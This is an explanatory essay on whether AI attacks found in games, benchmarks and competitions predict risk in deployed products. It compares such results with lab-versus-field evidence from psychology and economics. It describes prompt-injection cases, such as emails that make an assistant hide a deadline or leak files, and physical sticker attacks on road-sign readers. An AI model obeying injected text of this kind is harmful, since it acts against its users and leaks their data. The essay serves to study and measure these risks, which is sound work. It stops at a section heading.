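# When do AI vulnerabilities found in toy settings predict risk in deployed systems?

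## What does it mean for a test finding to predict a real risk?

Researchers find many attacks on AI systems in toy settings, meaning games, simulations, benchmarks and competitions built for testing, where a successful attack harms nobody. An attack that works there may not threaten a deployed system, which is an AI product in use with real permissions and data. Suppose a player in an online game persuades a language model to reveal a password it is guarding. A company that sells an email assistant built on a similar model would want to know whether its customers' mail is in danger.

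In *Tensor Trust*, Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023) published more than 126,000 attacks written by players of such a game. Each player instructed a model to output the words "access granted" only when it received a secret code. An opponent, who could see neither the instructions nor the code, then typed in whatever they liked. The game inserted this text between the defending player's opening and closing instructions and sent it all to the model. Some opponents got the model to reveal enough of its instructions to work out the code. Others got it to output "access granted" without the code.

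The trick works because the defender's instructions and the attacker's text reach the model as a single piece of text, and the model cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow. An email assistant has the same problem. Toyer and colleagues give the example of an inbox search tool that pastes the user's hundred latest emails into the model's input along with the search query. A spammer could send an email telling the model to list that email first. So the company has some reason to worry, though how much depends on details that the game leaves out.

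### Agents, harnesses and injected text

A modern email assistant is usually an agent, a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as a browser, mailbox or command line. A chatbot produces one reply, but *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an agent as repeatedly observing its environment, picking an action and executing it. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and determines which text counts as an instruction. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) defines a harness as having a loop of reasoning and action, an interface to tools, some management of what enters the model's input, and controls such as limits and checks. These controls normally include permissions. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) sorts actions by permission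 into those that run automatically, those that need someone's approval and those that the harness forbids.

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose, with permission, to find its weaknesses. The attack that matters most for agents is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the password game the injection is direct, since the attacker types it to the model. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants the text in something the model will read later, such as an email or a web page. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties to an indirect injection: a user with a legitimate task, the agent working on it, and an outside source with no authority to direct the agent. The danger grows with the agent's access, because an attacker who directs the agent can reach files and stored credentials that otherwise only the victim could open.

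*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case close to the company's worry. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. A fake marketing email in the inbox contains instructions to mark an important deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack works, the user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

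Comparing this with the game requires a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they can see and change, and how often they can try. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight et al., 2025) suggests judging whether a threat model is realistic by asking whether the attacker is the user or an outsider, what they want and why, whether they know which model they face, and whether they can keep probing it. In the game, the attacker is the user, who reads the model's reply and can try again with something better. Someone who sends a malicious email to an email assistant typically never sees the reply.

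Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge this kind of gap in their own work. In their public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Contestants could read the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger, which real attackers would have to find out for themselves. The researchers therefore treat their results as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. That bound does not cover an attacker who can send a second email after seeing what the first one did.

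Testers usually summarize such a test by its attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which an attack reaches its stated goal. In that competition, the rate ran from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least resistant. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that such a figure means little without its threat model and its judge, the person or program that decides what counts as success. The password game's judge checks for two words. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do the harmful thing and also keep it out of the agent's final answer, which is much harder. The rate also depends on which attacks the testers try. Wang and colleagues imagine a red team that tries one attack, succeeds and stops, and so reports a 100% success rate. If the team had also tried 99 attacks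 that failed, it would have reported 1% for the same model.

Even a carefully measured rate applies only to the attempts used to calculate it. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a drug trial. If 65% of the patients in a trial of a new treatment survive three years, we need a further inference to conclude anything about patients in general. That inference depends on external validity, the degree to which a result holds for systems, tasks, settings and times other than those tested.

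### Model, product and system

Part of the company's difficulty is that the password game tests a model with hardly anything around it, while the email assistant is an application built on a model. Wang and colleagues distinguish the model, which is a trained neural network, from the product, which is an application that uses the model, and from the system, which is the product in its surroundings, including monitoring tools, engineers and users. The gap between model and product can be tiny, as with a video generator that customers call directly, or very wide, as with an agent for financial analysis. The email company's product is the model plus a harness, filters and access to a mailbox. Its system also includes the security staff who can block a suspicious sender and the customer who might notice a strange message in the sent folder.

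The software around a model, called the harness, can make an attack easier. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran an agent called OpenClaw on a real virtual machine, with working test accounts for email and chat, using five different models. When they put the malicious request in an email, it succeeded 2% to 20% of the time, depending on the model. When they posted it in a group chat, it succeeded every time with all five models. They then read the harness code and found that it labelled group messages as the user's words but email content as tool output. That labelling is at least part of the explanation, and testing the models alone could not have revealed it.

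The software around a model can also make an attack harder. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a competition to attack a simulated email assistant protected by several defences, most of them detectors that flag suspicious text. In the first phase, roughly 24,000 of the submitted emails made the model issue exactly the tool call the attacker wanted, but the detectors flagged about 21,000 of them. A test of the whole assistant therefore counts about 3,000 successes, compared with 24,000 if the models had been tested alone.

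A deployed system's permissions can rule out a risk found in testing. If the company's assistant can read and summarise mail but cannot send it, an attacker cannot hijack it into sending any, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out. The attacker might still corrupt the summary.

### Existence, rate and harm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the fact that results on tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. The term covers several different failures of prediction. When the company asks whether it is "in danger", it might be asking any of these:

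- **Existence:** is the weakness that the game exposed also present in the email assistant?
- **Rate:** would an attack succeed there about as often as it did in the game?
- **Harm:** will somebody actually get hurt through it?

A test finding can correctly predict that a failure exists in deployed systems without correctly predicting how often it happens or how much harm it does. People often conflate these three predictions, and a headline about a broken model tends to imply all of them.

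Someone who looked at the password game in 2023 and predicted that a hostile email could one day make an office assistant act against its user would have been right. In January 2025, researchers at the security startup Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software, search a company's internal files and leak what it found, without the user clicking on anything. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the team spent about three months taking the product apart to find the flaw. Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss blamed a design in which agents handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". Players of the password game exploit the same confusion.

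That prediction still needed checking on the product itself. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a reproduced failure can settle whether a system is capable of the bad behaviour at all, which a clean run cannot do. But it settles this only for the system that failed. A failure in the game proves that the model in the game can fail, and is a reason to test the email assistant for the same behaviour.

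Rate is much more fragile. The player in the password game needs two words out of the model. An attacker in the simulated email assistant needed the software to pick out the hostile email and the detector to let it through, and then the model had to call the right tool with the right address and the right content. Abdelnabi and colleagues counted how many submissions survived each step in the first phase:

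| Step | Submissions remaining |
|---|---|
| Sent in by contestants | 371,000 |
| Retrieved by the assistant | 362,000 |
| Not flagged by a detector | 180,000 |
| Model called the email tool | 7,200 |
| Correct address | 6,100 |
| Correct content as well | 3,000 |

Less than 1% made it to the end. The steps also interfere with one another. Among the emails that the detectors flagged, about 19% got the model to call the tool, against 4% of the emails that slipped past. Text forceful enough to move the model tends to look like an attack. So a tester who measured the detectors and the models separately, then multiplied, would expect between 5% and 6% of retrieved emails to get past the detector and trigger the tool, when only about 2% did. (These figures pool several models and defences, so the exact size of the discrepancy shouldn't be taken too seriously.)

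These results can't be used to convert a success rate in the password game into one for an email assistant. The email assistant was also a simulation, the two tests used different models and contestants, and nobody ran the same set of attacks through both. The group chat result also shows that the deployed rate isn't always lower. The safest conclusion is that a success rate from a password game is close to useless as an estimate of the rate in an email product, even when the underlying weakness is identical.

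For an attack to cause harm, somebody also has to want to carry it out and find it worth the trouble, and the mailbox has to contain something worth taking. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft gave the Copilot flaw, which Aim named EchoLeak, 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, and the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known exploitation against customers. A similar flaw called ShadowLeak, which affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail, was also fixed, with no evidence of a campaign against victims.

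The absence of known exploitation does not rule out exploitation, particularly here, since by Gruss's account the attack made Copilot hide where its instructions had come from. But as far as anyone has shown, EchoLeak hurt no customers, although it was a real weakness in a widely used product. A future attack with a low success rate could still hurt them, because attackers can easily send many emails, and one leak of a sensitive document could matter more than thousands of failed attempts.

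### False alarms and misses

The company can make two kinds of error if it relies on a test. A false alarm is an attack that works in the test but fails against the deployed system, and a miss is the reverse.

The 21,000 flagged emails would have been false alarms for anyone who tested only the bare models and assumed that the complete assistant would behave the same way. A test can also miss a risk. Zhao and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant of their five models, withstood all 50 attacks hidden in local files and all 50 hidden in posts on a public code-sharing site, but all 15 group chat attacks succeeded. A tester who tried only the first two kinds of attack would have missed the risk from group chat.

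Whether a test finding counts as a false alarm also depends on what the tester used it to predict. If an attack succeeds half the time in a game but 1% of the time in a product, the game result was a badly misleading estimate of the product's rate but a correct warning that the product has the weakness.

A false alarm mostly hurts the company and the people who would have used its product. Engineers spend weeks on a problem that the filters already handle, or the company withholds a useful feature. It might also tighten its filters until they block legitimate mail, which can easily happen because ordinary work email is full of instructions and so resembles an attack. The text classifiers in *LLMail-Inject* struggled with this resemblance and caught only 60% to 68% of the first-phase emails that had triggered the tool. A false alarm can also scare away a firm from using agents, which then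 loses whatever they would have done for it. Gruss told Goldman that every Fortune 500 company he knew was "terrified" of putting agents into production, though he may be overstating this, since Aim sells protection against such attacks.

A missed vulnerability harms the company too, through repairs and lost reputation, but much of the damage falls on people who had no say in the testing, such as the customer whose mail leaks and everyone who wrote to that customer in confidence. They may not find out about the leak. Dziemian and colleagues note that users tend to see only an agent's final response, and that the logs of its actions are too long and complex for most people to check. Customers can't easily judge the risk beforehand either. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 deployed agents. The developers of 25 disclose no internal safety results, and there is no information about third-party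 testing for 23.

Governments face the same two errors on a larger scale, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". Acting on early findings that turn out to be false alarms may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves the public exposed to whatever the tests missed.

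## How well do laboratory results predict field results in other sciences?

An AI company weighing false alarms against misses would like to know how often test results hold up in real use, but nobody has a good figure because researchers have rarely measured the same attack both in a test and on a live product. Psychologists and economists have had this problem for much longer. They run many of their experiments on students in university laboratories, and critics object that a student playing a short game for small sums may behave quite differently from a worker or a voter. For some topics, other researchers have also run a version of the experiment in the field, meaning the workplaces, schools and elections where the behaviour normally occurs, so we can count how often the two results match.

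### How often the laboratory and the field agree

In 1999, the psychologists Craig Anderson, James Lindsay and Brad Bushman collected 38 comparisons of average laboratory and field effects from 21 meta-analyses. A meta-analysis combines many studies of one topic into an average effect, which measures how strongly two things are related, such as violent media and aggression. Anderson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between the laboratory and field averages, and concluded that laboratory research was finding "truth, not triviality". A correlation of 1 would mean that field effects rise exactly in step with laboratory effects, and 0 would mean that laboratory effects don't help predict field effects.

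Mitchell (2012) notes in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* that other psychologists then cited this result to argue that their own new findings would probably generalise. He doubted that 38 comparisons were enough to support that argument. He went through more than 1,100 papers and found 217 comparisons in 82 meta-analyses. Some are not strictly comparisons of laboratory and field, such as those between artificial and real groups, or between imagined and real wrongs in studies of forgiveness. The overall correlation was 0.71, or 0.64 with one extreme pair included.

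The broad agreement held in a much larger sample. But 30 of 215 effects, or 14%, changed sign, meaning that what raised an outcome in the laboratory lowered it in the field, or the reverse. Effect sizes also differed a lot between the two settings. The average effect was 0.17 in both, on a scale where 0.1 counts as small and 0.5 as large, but the gaps between paired effects had a standard deviation of 0.18, about as large as the average effect.

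The overall figure also hides large differences between kinds of research:

| Laboratory effects | Pairs | Correlation with field | Changed sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational psychology | 72 | 0.89 | 2.8% |
| Social psychology | 80 | 0.53 | 26.3% |
| Small effects, all subfields | 112 | 0.47 | 22.7% |
| Medium effects, all subfields | 66 | 0.56 | 6.1% |
| Large effects, all subfields | 38 | 0.83 | 2.6% |

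Without occupational psychology, the study of people at work, the overall correlation falls to 0.55. The figures for subfields are also sensitive to outliers. Social psychology's correlation falls from 0.53 to 0.29 if we include the extreme pair that Mitchell left out. Correlations for individual topics range from 0.28 for gender differences to 0.97 for the behaviour of organisations. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, Mitchell says external validity is something "you have to take finding by finding, setting by setting".

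Social psychologists study more small effects, which probably explains part of the difference between the two subfields. Fradera (2012), in *How do occupational psychology lab experiments hold up in the real world?*, points out that a small effect can reverse much more easily than a large one. If conditions in the field push an effect 0.1 in the opposite direction, an effect of 0.05 reverses, but an effect of 0.5 only drops to 0.4.

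This gives some reason to take an attack more seriously if it succeeds nearly every time than if it succeeds once in fifty attempts. I wouldn't rely on it heavily, because software can completely remove even a large effect.

A filter that recognises one particular attack can cut that attack's success rate from 90% to zero, whereas few influences on human behaviour have such a large effect.

Mitchell also suspects that occupational psychologists design experiments that better predict field results. They often copy real working conditions in the laboratory, while social psychologists more often try to produce the right feeling or thought by any means that works, however unlike ordinary life. Occupational psychologists also have a tradition of distrusting laboratory studies, which may push them to anticipate objections. Mitchell did not test these explanations. If the first is right, AI testers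 should prefer real mail software and real accounts, which Zhao and colleagues used, to imitations.

All of these correlations probably overstate how well a single experiment predicts field results. Each effect is an average over several studies, which reduces the influence of any one study's quirks, and meta-analyses are usually written only about topics that have already had a fair amount of research. A red-team finding, by contrast, is often one team's test of a few models.

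### Which comparisons get made

Economists have also debated whether laboratory results generalise. Steven Levitt and John List doubted that they do, because the participants are mostly Western students who know someone is watching them and play for small stakes. Colin Camerer replied that close comparisons of laboratory and field results mostly show agreement. Coppock and Green (2015) tried to settle the matter by collecting the evidence systematically in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*.

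They started with about 80 articles and kept 12 pairs of studies in which researchers had explicitly matched a laboratory experiment with a field experiment. Both experiments in each pair estimated the effect of something the researchers had assigned at random, or nearly so. The matches were often loose. One pair compared how many computer mazes people solved with how fast children ran in a playground. Another compared bribery among Canadian students with bribery among temporary workers in Burkina Faso.

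The 12 pairs yielded 21 effects, with a rank correlation of 0.73. A rank correlation measures how similar the order of the effects is in the lab and the field, regardless of their sizes. Coppock and Green recalculated it after removing up to ten effects, and the middle half of the results stayed between about 0.6 and 0.8. But the correlation fell to 0.56 when they counted all 17 outcomes from one study of newspapers instead of a single typical one.

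Noise from small samples tends to hide agreement, so they also estimated the ordinary correlation without that noise and got 0.80. *Errata*, an undated note on Coppock's website, corrects that estimate to 0.73 and leaves the rank correlation unchanged.

Coppock and Green warn that the published pairs may not be typical. Researchers and journals may prefer striking agreement or striking disagreement, and nobody knows how many less striking comparisons go unpublished. Coppock and Green illustrate the problem with eight invented pairs of experiments whose results correlate at only 0.14. Leaving two of the eight unreported raises the correlation among the other six to 0.76.

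The same thing could easily happen with AI attacks. A researcher who takes an attack found in a game and tries it on a commercial product can publish the result if it works, but may just move on to another attack if it fails. A collection of published cases would then make games look like better predictors than they are.

Coppock and Green suggest starting with field experiments and then looking for parallel laboratory tests. For AI, that would mean taking attacks that are known to work on products, such as EchoLeak, and checking whether existing test suites would have caught them. This would measure how often the suites miss real attacks. Measuring false alarms, where an attack succeeds in a test but fails on a product, would require trying every successful test attack on a product.

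### Why the order can survive when the sizes do not

Vanhove and Harms (2015), in *Reconciling the Two Disciplines of Organisational Science*, compared 203 pairs of laboratory and field averages from research on work. The mean effect was 0.25 in the laboratory and 0.14 in the field. The correlation between laboratory and field effects was 0.61, so effects that were larger in the laboratory tended to be larger in the field.

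Effects could look larger in a laboratory because the experimenter removes most of the things that would normally compete for a person's attention. For example, someone watching a political advertisement in a laboratory can't change the channel or check their email, as they could at home. If ordinary life weakens every effect by about the same proportion, the effects will be smaller outside the laboratory, but their order by size will stay the same.

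Suppose three attacks succeed 60%, 30% and 10% of the time in a test, and a product's defences halve these rates to 30%, 15% and 5%. The test overstates all three rates, but the attacks rank in the same order in both settings (a rank correlation of 1), so the test still correctly shows which attack to fix first.

The order of effects by size changes when some weaken more than others in the field. A correlation of 0.61 between laboratory and field effects suggests that this happens fairly often. If both sets of effects roughly follow a bell curve, the larger of two randomly chosen laboratory effects is also the larger in the field about seven times in ten, compared with five in ten by chance.

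Vanhove and Harms also found that the conditions under which laboratory and field results match in size differ from those under which they match in order. In studies of workplace characteristics, for instance, the order held up relatively well but the sizes did not.

If a team ranks AI attacks by their success against an undefended model, the top-ranked attacks could be the ones that a detector would stop. Detectors tend to flag the most forceful text, as they did in Abdelnabi and colleagues' competition.

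There is no standard amount by which to reduce laboratory results when predicting field results. Vanhove and Harms found that effects shrank by almost half in the field, but Mitchell found no average shrinkage. A company therefore has no good basis for halving every test result to account for real-world conditions.

### What differs between a test and a product

Discussions of external validity usually divide it into four dimensions, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach called units, treatments, outcomes and settings. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity* notes that Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) used nearly the same list in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, with persons in place of units.

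Coppock and Green describe two studies of voting that differ on all four. The last column below gives a counterpart for each dimension in AI testing:

| Dimension | Laboratory study | Field study | In an AI test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Undergraduates | Registered voters | The model and version, and the tasks that users give it |
| Treatments | Letting others see whether a participant votes | Mail from a real candidate | The attack text and the route by which it arrives |
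| Outcomes | A vote in a game, about 90 seconds later | Answers to an interview after the election | Whatever the judge counts as success |
| Settings | An abstract election with no outside information | A real campaign, with competing messages | The harness, permissions, filters and human supervisors |

The password game and an email assistant also differ on all four. For example, the game's outcome is two words of text, while the assistant's might be a message sent to a stranger. An intervention can easily affect one outcome but not the other. Coppock and Green imagine a campaign that strengthens people's sense of civic duty and so gets them to vote in real elections, but has little effect on how they spend tokens in a voting game.

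Whether two treatments count as the same depends on a theory of how they work. Coppock and Green discuss a postcard reminding people that voting is a matter of public record, a note on a door about saving energy, and a laboratory game in which people share out money in public. These have little in common unless you think they all work by making people feel that others will notice if they break a social norm. Treating a password game and a malicious email as the same kind of attack also depends on a theory, that models fail to keep trusted instructions apart from untrusted text. If an attack worked for some other reason, such as a quirk in how the game joined its pieces of text, the comparison would not hold.

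A finding of no difference can be useful. If an attack succeeds equally often by email and by web page, testers can ignore that distinction and spend their time on others.

Ideally, researchers would learn which differences between the laboratory and the field matter by changing one at a time. Coppock and Green found nobody who had done this. The laboratory and field studies they compared differed in several ways at once, so even matching results could be an accident of two differences cancelling out. AI testers can restore a model and its surroundings to the same starting state and rerun the test with one change, which is impossible with voters. Zhao and colleagues came close to changing only one thing when they ran five models inside the same agent software.

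### Experiments that show what can happen

Some experiments don't need to resemble the real world. The psychologist Douglas Mook defended artificial experiments in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983). Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, summarises the paper's main point as a distinction between "what can happen" and "what does happen". To show that something can happen, a researcher needs only one setting in which it does, however artificial.

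This is the best defence of the password game. Its players showed that a typed message can override a model's instructions, and the game's artificiality doesn't weaken that finding.

Mook also argued that an artificial setting sometimes makes a result stronger. If an effect appears under conditions that ought to prevent it, we have more reason to expect it under easier ones. So a tester should ask whether the attacker's task was harder or easier in the test than it would be in real life. An attack is a serious warning if it succeeds against stronger defences than the product has, and the attacker knows less than a real one would. The contestants whom Dziemian and colleagues studied had an easier task than a real attacker would.

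Chow thought that Mook had conceded too much by saying that experimenters need not generalise. In Chow's view, an artificial observation may be exactly what a theory needs. Suppose you find a wet road and want to know whether it rained or somebody washed the road. Checking the leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree separates the two explanations much better than checking the streets in a nearby town. The streets are more like the road, but somebody could have washed them too, whereas washing the road would probably not wet the leaves.

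A stripped-down AI test can also isolate a cause. To test whether mislabelling explains why Zhao and colleagues' group chat attacks succeeded, researchers could give a model the same text twice and change only the label. The test would not resemble a real office, but it would reveal more about the cause than another realistic simulation.

Mook's defence is limited because a result that shows what "can happen" may apply to very few cases. In 2009, the psychologists Song and Schwarz found that people rated food additives as more harmful when the names were hard to pronounce. Bahník and Vranka later got the same result with the same ten names, but the effect disappeared when they used fifty new names generated by a standard procedure. The original finding may therefore apply to little beyond those ten names. An attack that depends on the exact wording of one prompt and the quirks of one model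 could be just as narrow.

How closely laboratory and field results need to match depends on the decision. Mitchell observes that even a weak match may be enough for a researcher to pursue a topic, while a strong one may not justify an organisation paying for an expensive programme. Similarly, an attack that works once in a game is worth an afternoon's testing on a product, but that single success is a poor reason to withdraw the product.

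### Adjusting a test result to fit a product

Sometimes a researcher can do better than guess, by working out what differs between the two settings and correcting for it. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give the example of a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results we want to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works differently at different ages, the overall result from Los Angeles will be wrong for New York. But if it works the same way on people of the same age in both cities, we can take the effect for each age group in Los Angeles and average these effects using New York's ages:

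```
P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)
```

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is the age group. do(x) means that the experimenter imposes the treatment, rather than observing people who chose it. The asterisk marks quantities for New York, so the left side is the probability of the outcome in New York if everyone there got the treatment. On the right, the first term comes from the trial and the second is the share of New Yorkers in each age group. Σ means we add up the results over all the groups. Pearl and Bareinboim call this equation a transport formula. Statisticians also call it re-weighting or post-stratification, as *Causal inference methods for combining randomized trials and observational studies* (2020) notes.

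The same arithmetic works for AI attacks. In this invented example, an assistant reads some emails in full but sees only summaries of web pages:

| Where the attack sits | Success rate | Share of attacks in test | Share of attacks in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email read in full | 40% | 80% | 10% |
| Summarised web page | 5% | 20% | 90% |

The overall success rate in the test is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 33%. For the deployed assistant, the formula gives 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5% = 8.5%. The deployed rate is lower because the more dangerous kind of attack makes up 10% of attacks instead of 80%, not because the model is safer.

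This adjustment works only if the rates of 40% and 5% are the same in the product as in the test. If the product's summaries copy more text from each page, attacks on summarised pages might succeed 20% of the time. The overall rate would then be 22%, far above the adjusted estimate of 8.5%.

Re-weighting can also fail if researchers choose the wrong categories. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the researchers in Los Angeles recorded language skills instead of age. Language skills don't change how people respond to the treatment, but they are correlated with age, which does. If New Yorkers acquire those skills younger, people with the same skills will have different ages in the two cities, and re-weighting by skill will give the wrong answer. An AI tester would make the same mistake by recording only whether an attack came from an email or a web page, when its success depends on whether the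 model reads the full text. If the product summarises half of its emails, and summaries protect emails as well as they protect pages, the success rate for emails is 22.5%, not 40%.

The formula also doesn't work for a category that the test left out. For example, re-weighting the results for emails and web pages will not produce a success rate for group chat.

Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers usually list threats to generalisation and seldom state the assumptions that would permit it. Researchers look prudent when they list threats but invite criticism when they state assumptions. Pearl and Bareinboim's method is to draw a diagram of causes and mark each place where the population studied and the target population might differ. By leaving a place unmarked, the researcher claims that the two are alike there, and others can dispute that claim. If the researcher has to mark every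 place, nothing carries over from the experiment. A tester could do the same for an AI assistant by stating, for example, that the test and the product use the same model and summariser and differ only in their mix of content.

Even that mix is harder to measure than the ages of New Yorkers, because the shares in the formula have to describe attacks, and a company can normally observe only the ordinary emails and pages that its assistant reads. The mix can also change, because attackers choose where to strike. Pearl and Bareinboim describe a similar problem in medicine. Once a long trial shows that cholesterol predicts heart disease, drug makers rush to sell cholesterol-lowering products, and the population no longer looks like the one in the trial. If attackers learn that full emails work eight times as often as summarised pages, they may stop using pages. The success rate in the invented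 example would then climb from 8.5% towards 40%, even if the assistant stayed the same.

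## What happened when attacks on road-sign readers and Go programs left the laboratory?

Researchers have tried the same attacks in the laboratory and on real products for two kinds of AI system with a longer record than language agents. They have been attacking the software that reads road signs for cars since 2017, and KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, since 2022. Most of the sign attacks failed on cars sold to the public, but the attack on KataGo also beat copies that strangers were running on a public server.

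### Stickers on stop signs

In the best-known early attack, described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A neural network then mistook it for the sign the researchers had chosen, in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving car. The network was a research model and not part of any car.

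Sceptics objected that a driver approaches a sign from far away and at a changing angle, so a pattern that works from one spot poses little threat. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) reports an experiment in which researchers altered images of stop signs using three other attack methods, printed them and photographed them from several distances. Most of the alterations stopped working, and more failed as the distance grew.

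In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues then tested the sticker signs on two standard detectors, and neither was fooled. A detector has to find the sign in a whole street scene, while the network in the sticker experiment only had to identify a sign that someone had already cropped and resized. Lu and colleagues argued that this cropping removed most of the effect of distance and angle.

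Lu, Sibai and Fabry were right to include "currently" in their title. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists six attacks from 2017 to 2024 that used real stickers or posters to make sign readers miss a sign or see a false one. Lu, Sibai and Fabry made the earliest. Only two of the six teams had tried their attack on a commercial car, and each used a single model of car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), which is not on the list, also reported success against a commercial system.

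### Thirty tests on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best sellers in the United States. They concentrated on hiding attacks, which stop a car from noticing a real sign. Carmakers keep their software secret, so the researchers designed the stickers against two public models and hoped that the attacks would transfer, meaning that they would also work on a target they were not designed for. (People who attack commercial language models often have to hope for the same thing.)

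The researchers picked the three hiding attacks that had already transferred between research models in physical tests. One car read only stop signs, two read only speed limits and one read both, making five pairs of car and sign type. With three attacks and two public models, there were 30 combinations to test. The researchers drove past each sign three times on the roof of a parking structure, and counted an attack as successful if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

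In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car displayed the sign every time. The other two attacks both hid a stop sign from the same car on all three passes. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original researchers transferred these attacks between research models.

| Attack | Success on other research models | Combinations beaten on cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (the sticker attack, adapted to detectors) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
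| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The laboratory results did not show which attack posed the greatest risk to commercial cars. One success in ten is too close to none in ten to show that the order of the attacks reversed, but the strongest attack in the laboratory failed on all four cars, although its inventors had reported that it fooled an unnamed commercial car. The weakest attack, RP2, hid the stop sign from one car on every pass. A product can be easier to fool than the research models, as this car was, and the researchers could only guess why.

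These figures are rough, since one more success would have raised the overall rate to 10%. The researchers also had to rebuild all three attacks because nobody had published the code, but their versions performed about as well as the originals or better on the models the attacks were designed against.

### How a car's memory changes the outcome

Wang, Xie and colleagues suspected that the cars were storing signs in memory. To check, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded every time as if the sign were there. Ordinary frame-to-frame object tracking typically drops an object within about three seconds of losing sight of it, but these cars kept a sign in memory until they had passed its position.

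Suppose a car approaches a stop sign covered in stickers. From 50 to 20 metres away, the stickers prevent the network from recognising the sign. Between 20 and 15 metres they fail, so the software stores the sign and its position, and the dashboard shows it. From 15 metres onward the stickers work again, but this no longer matters because the car has already stored the sign. A laboratory test that averages over all the frames would give this attack a high score, even though the driver saw the warning.

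A false sign benefits from the same memory. It needs to fool the network only once, and the car will then remember it. Wang, Xie and colleagues express this by dividing the approach into *m* stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. If an attack works with probability *x* in each stretch, its chances against the whole car are:

```
hiding a real sign:   x^m
faking a sign:        1 − (1 − x)^m
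```

Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of working in each of five stretches. Hiding a sign succeeds only about 3% of the time because the attack must work in all five, while faking a sign succeeds about 97% of the time because it needs to work in only one. The usual laboratory measure would give 50% for both.

The full version of the formula lets the success rate vary with distance. Against the model it was designed to fool, RP2 worked almost every time beyond 20 metres but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres. Its average success rate was 56.8%, which fell to 6.6% after the researchers accounted for memory. When they transferred the three attacks to six other research models, the average success rate fell from 39.1% to 12.6%, much closer to the result on the cars.

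Multiplying the probabilities assumes that success in one stretch is independent of success in the next. But stickers that work at 20 metres probably have a better than average chance of working at 15 metres, so the formula likely makes hiding look harder than it is and faking look easier than it is.

Hiding attacks are also more likely to succeed when the car is moving faster. The number of stretches is the distance at which the car can first read the sign, divided by how far the car travels while storing it, so a faster car has fewer stretches. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph, at which a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres. At 30 mph it takes less than four. Suppose a car can first read a sign at 50 metres and needs one second to store it, and an attack works 90% of the time in each second. By the formula, the attack would hide the sign on about 9% of approaches at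 5 mph and about 67% at 30 mph. The rooftop test may therefore have made the hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on an ordinary road.

Memory can't be the whole explanation either. One car showed no sign of having it but still resisted all six attacks the researchers tried, and the car that twice failed to detect a stop sign did have it. The cars' networks may differ from the public models in ways that make the attacks fail, but nobody outside the companies can inspect them to check.

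Evidence so far supports the prediction about false signs. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make patterns that look like graffiti or advertisements but that sign readers misidentify as signs. They drove two commercial cars past the patterns, ten times for each set-up, and a false speed limit or "children crossing" sign appeared on the display 97% of the time. After each pass they moved the car away and cleared its memory, so that a sign stored on one run couldn't count as a success on the next.

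This attack was also newer and stronger, so memory may explain only part of the result. The test of whether a car would brake for a false sign took place only in a simulator, where the car stopped needlessly in all ten runs.

Some researchers still test only on laboratory models. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), for example, tested research models on photographs of altered signs printed on A4 paper.

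### An attacker trained to beat KataGo

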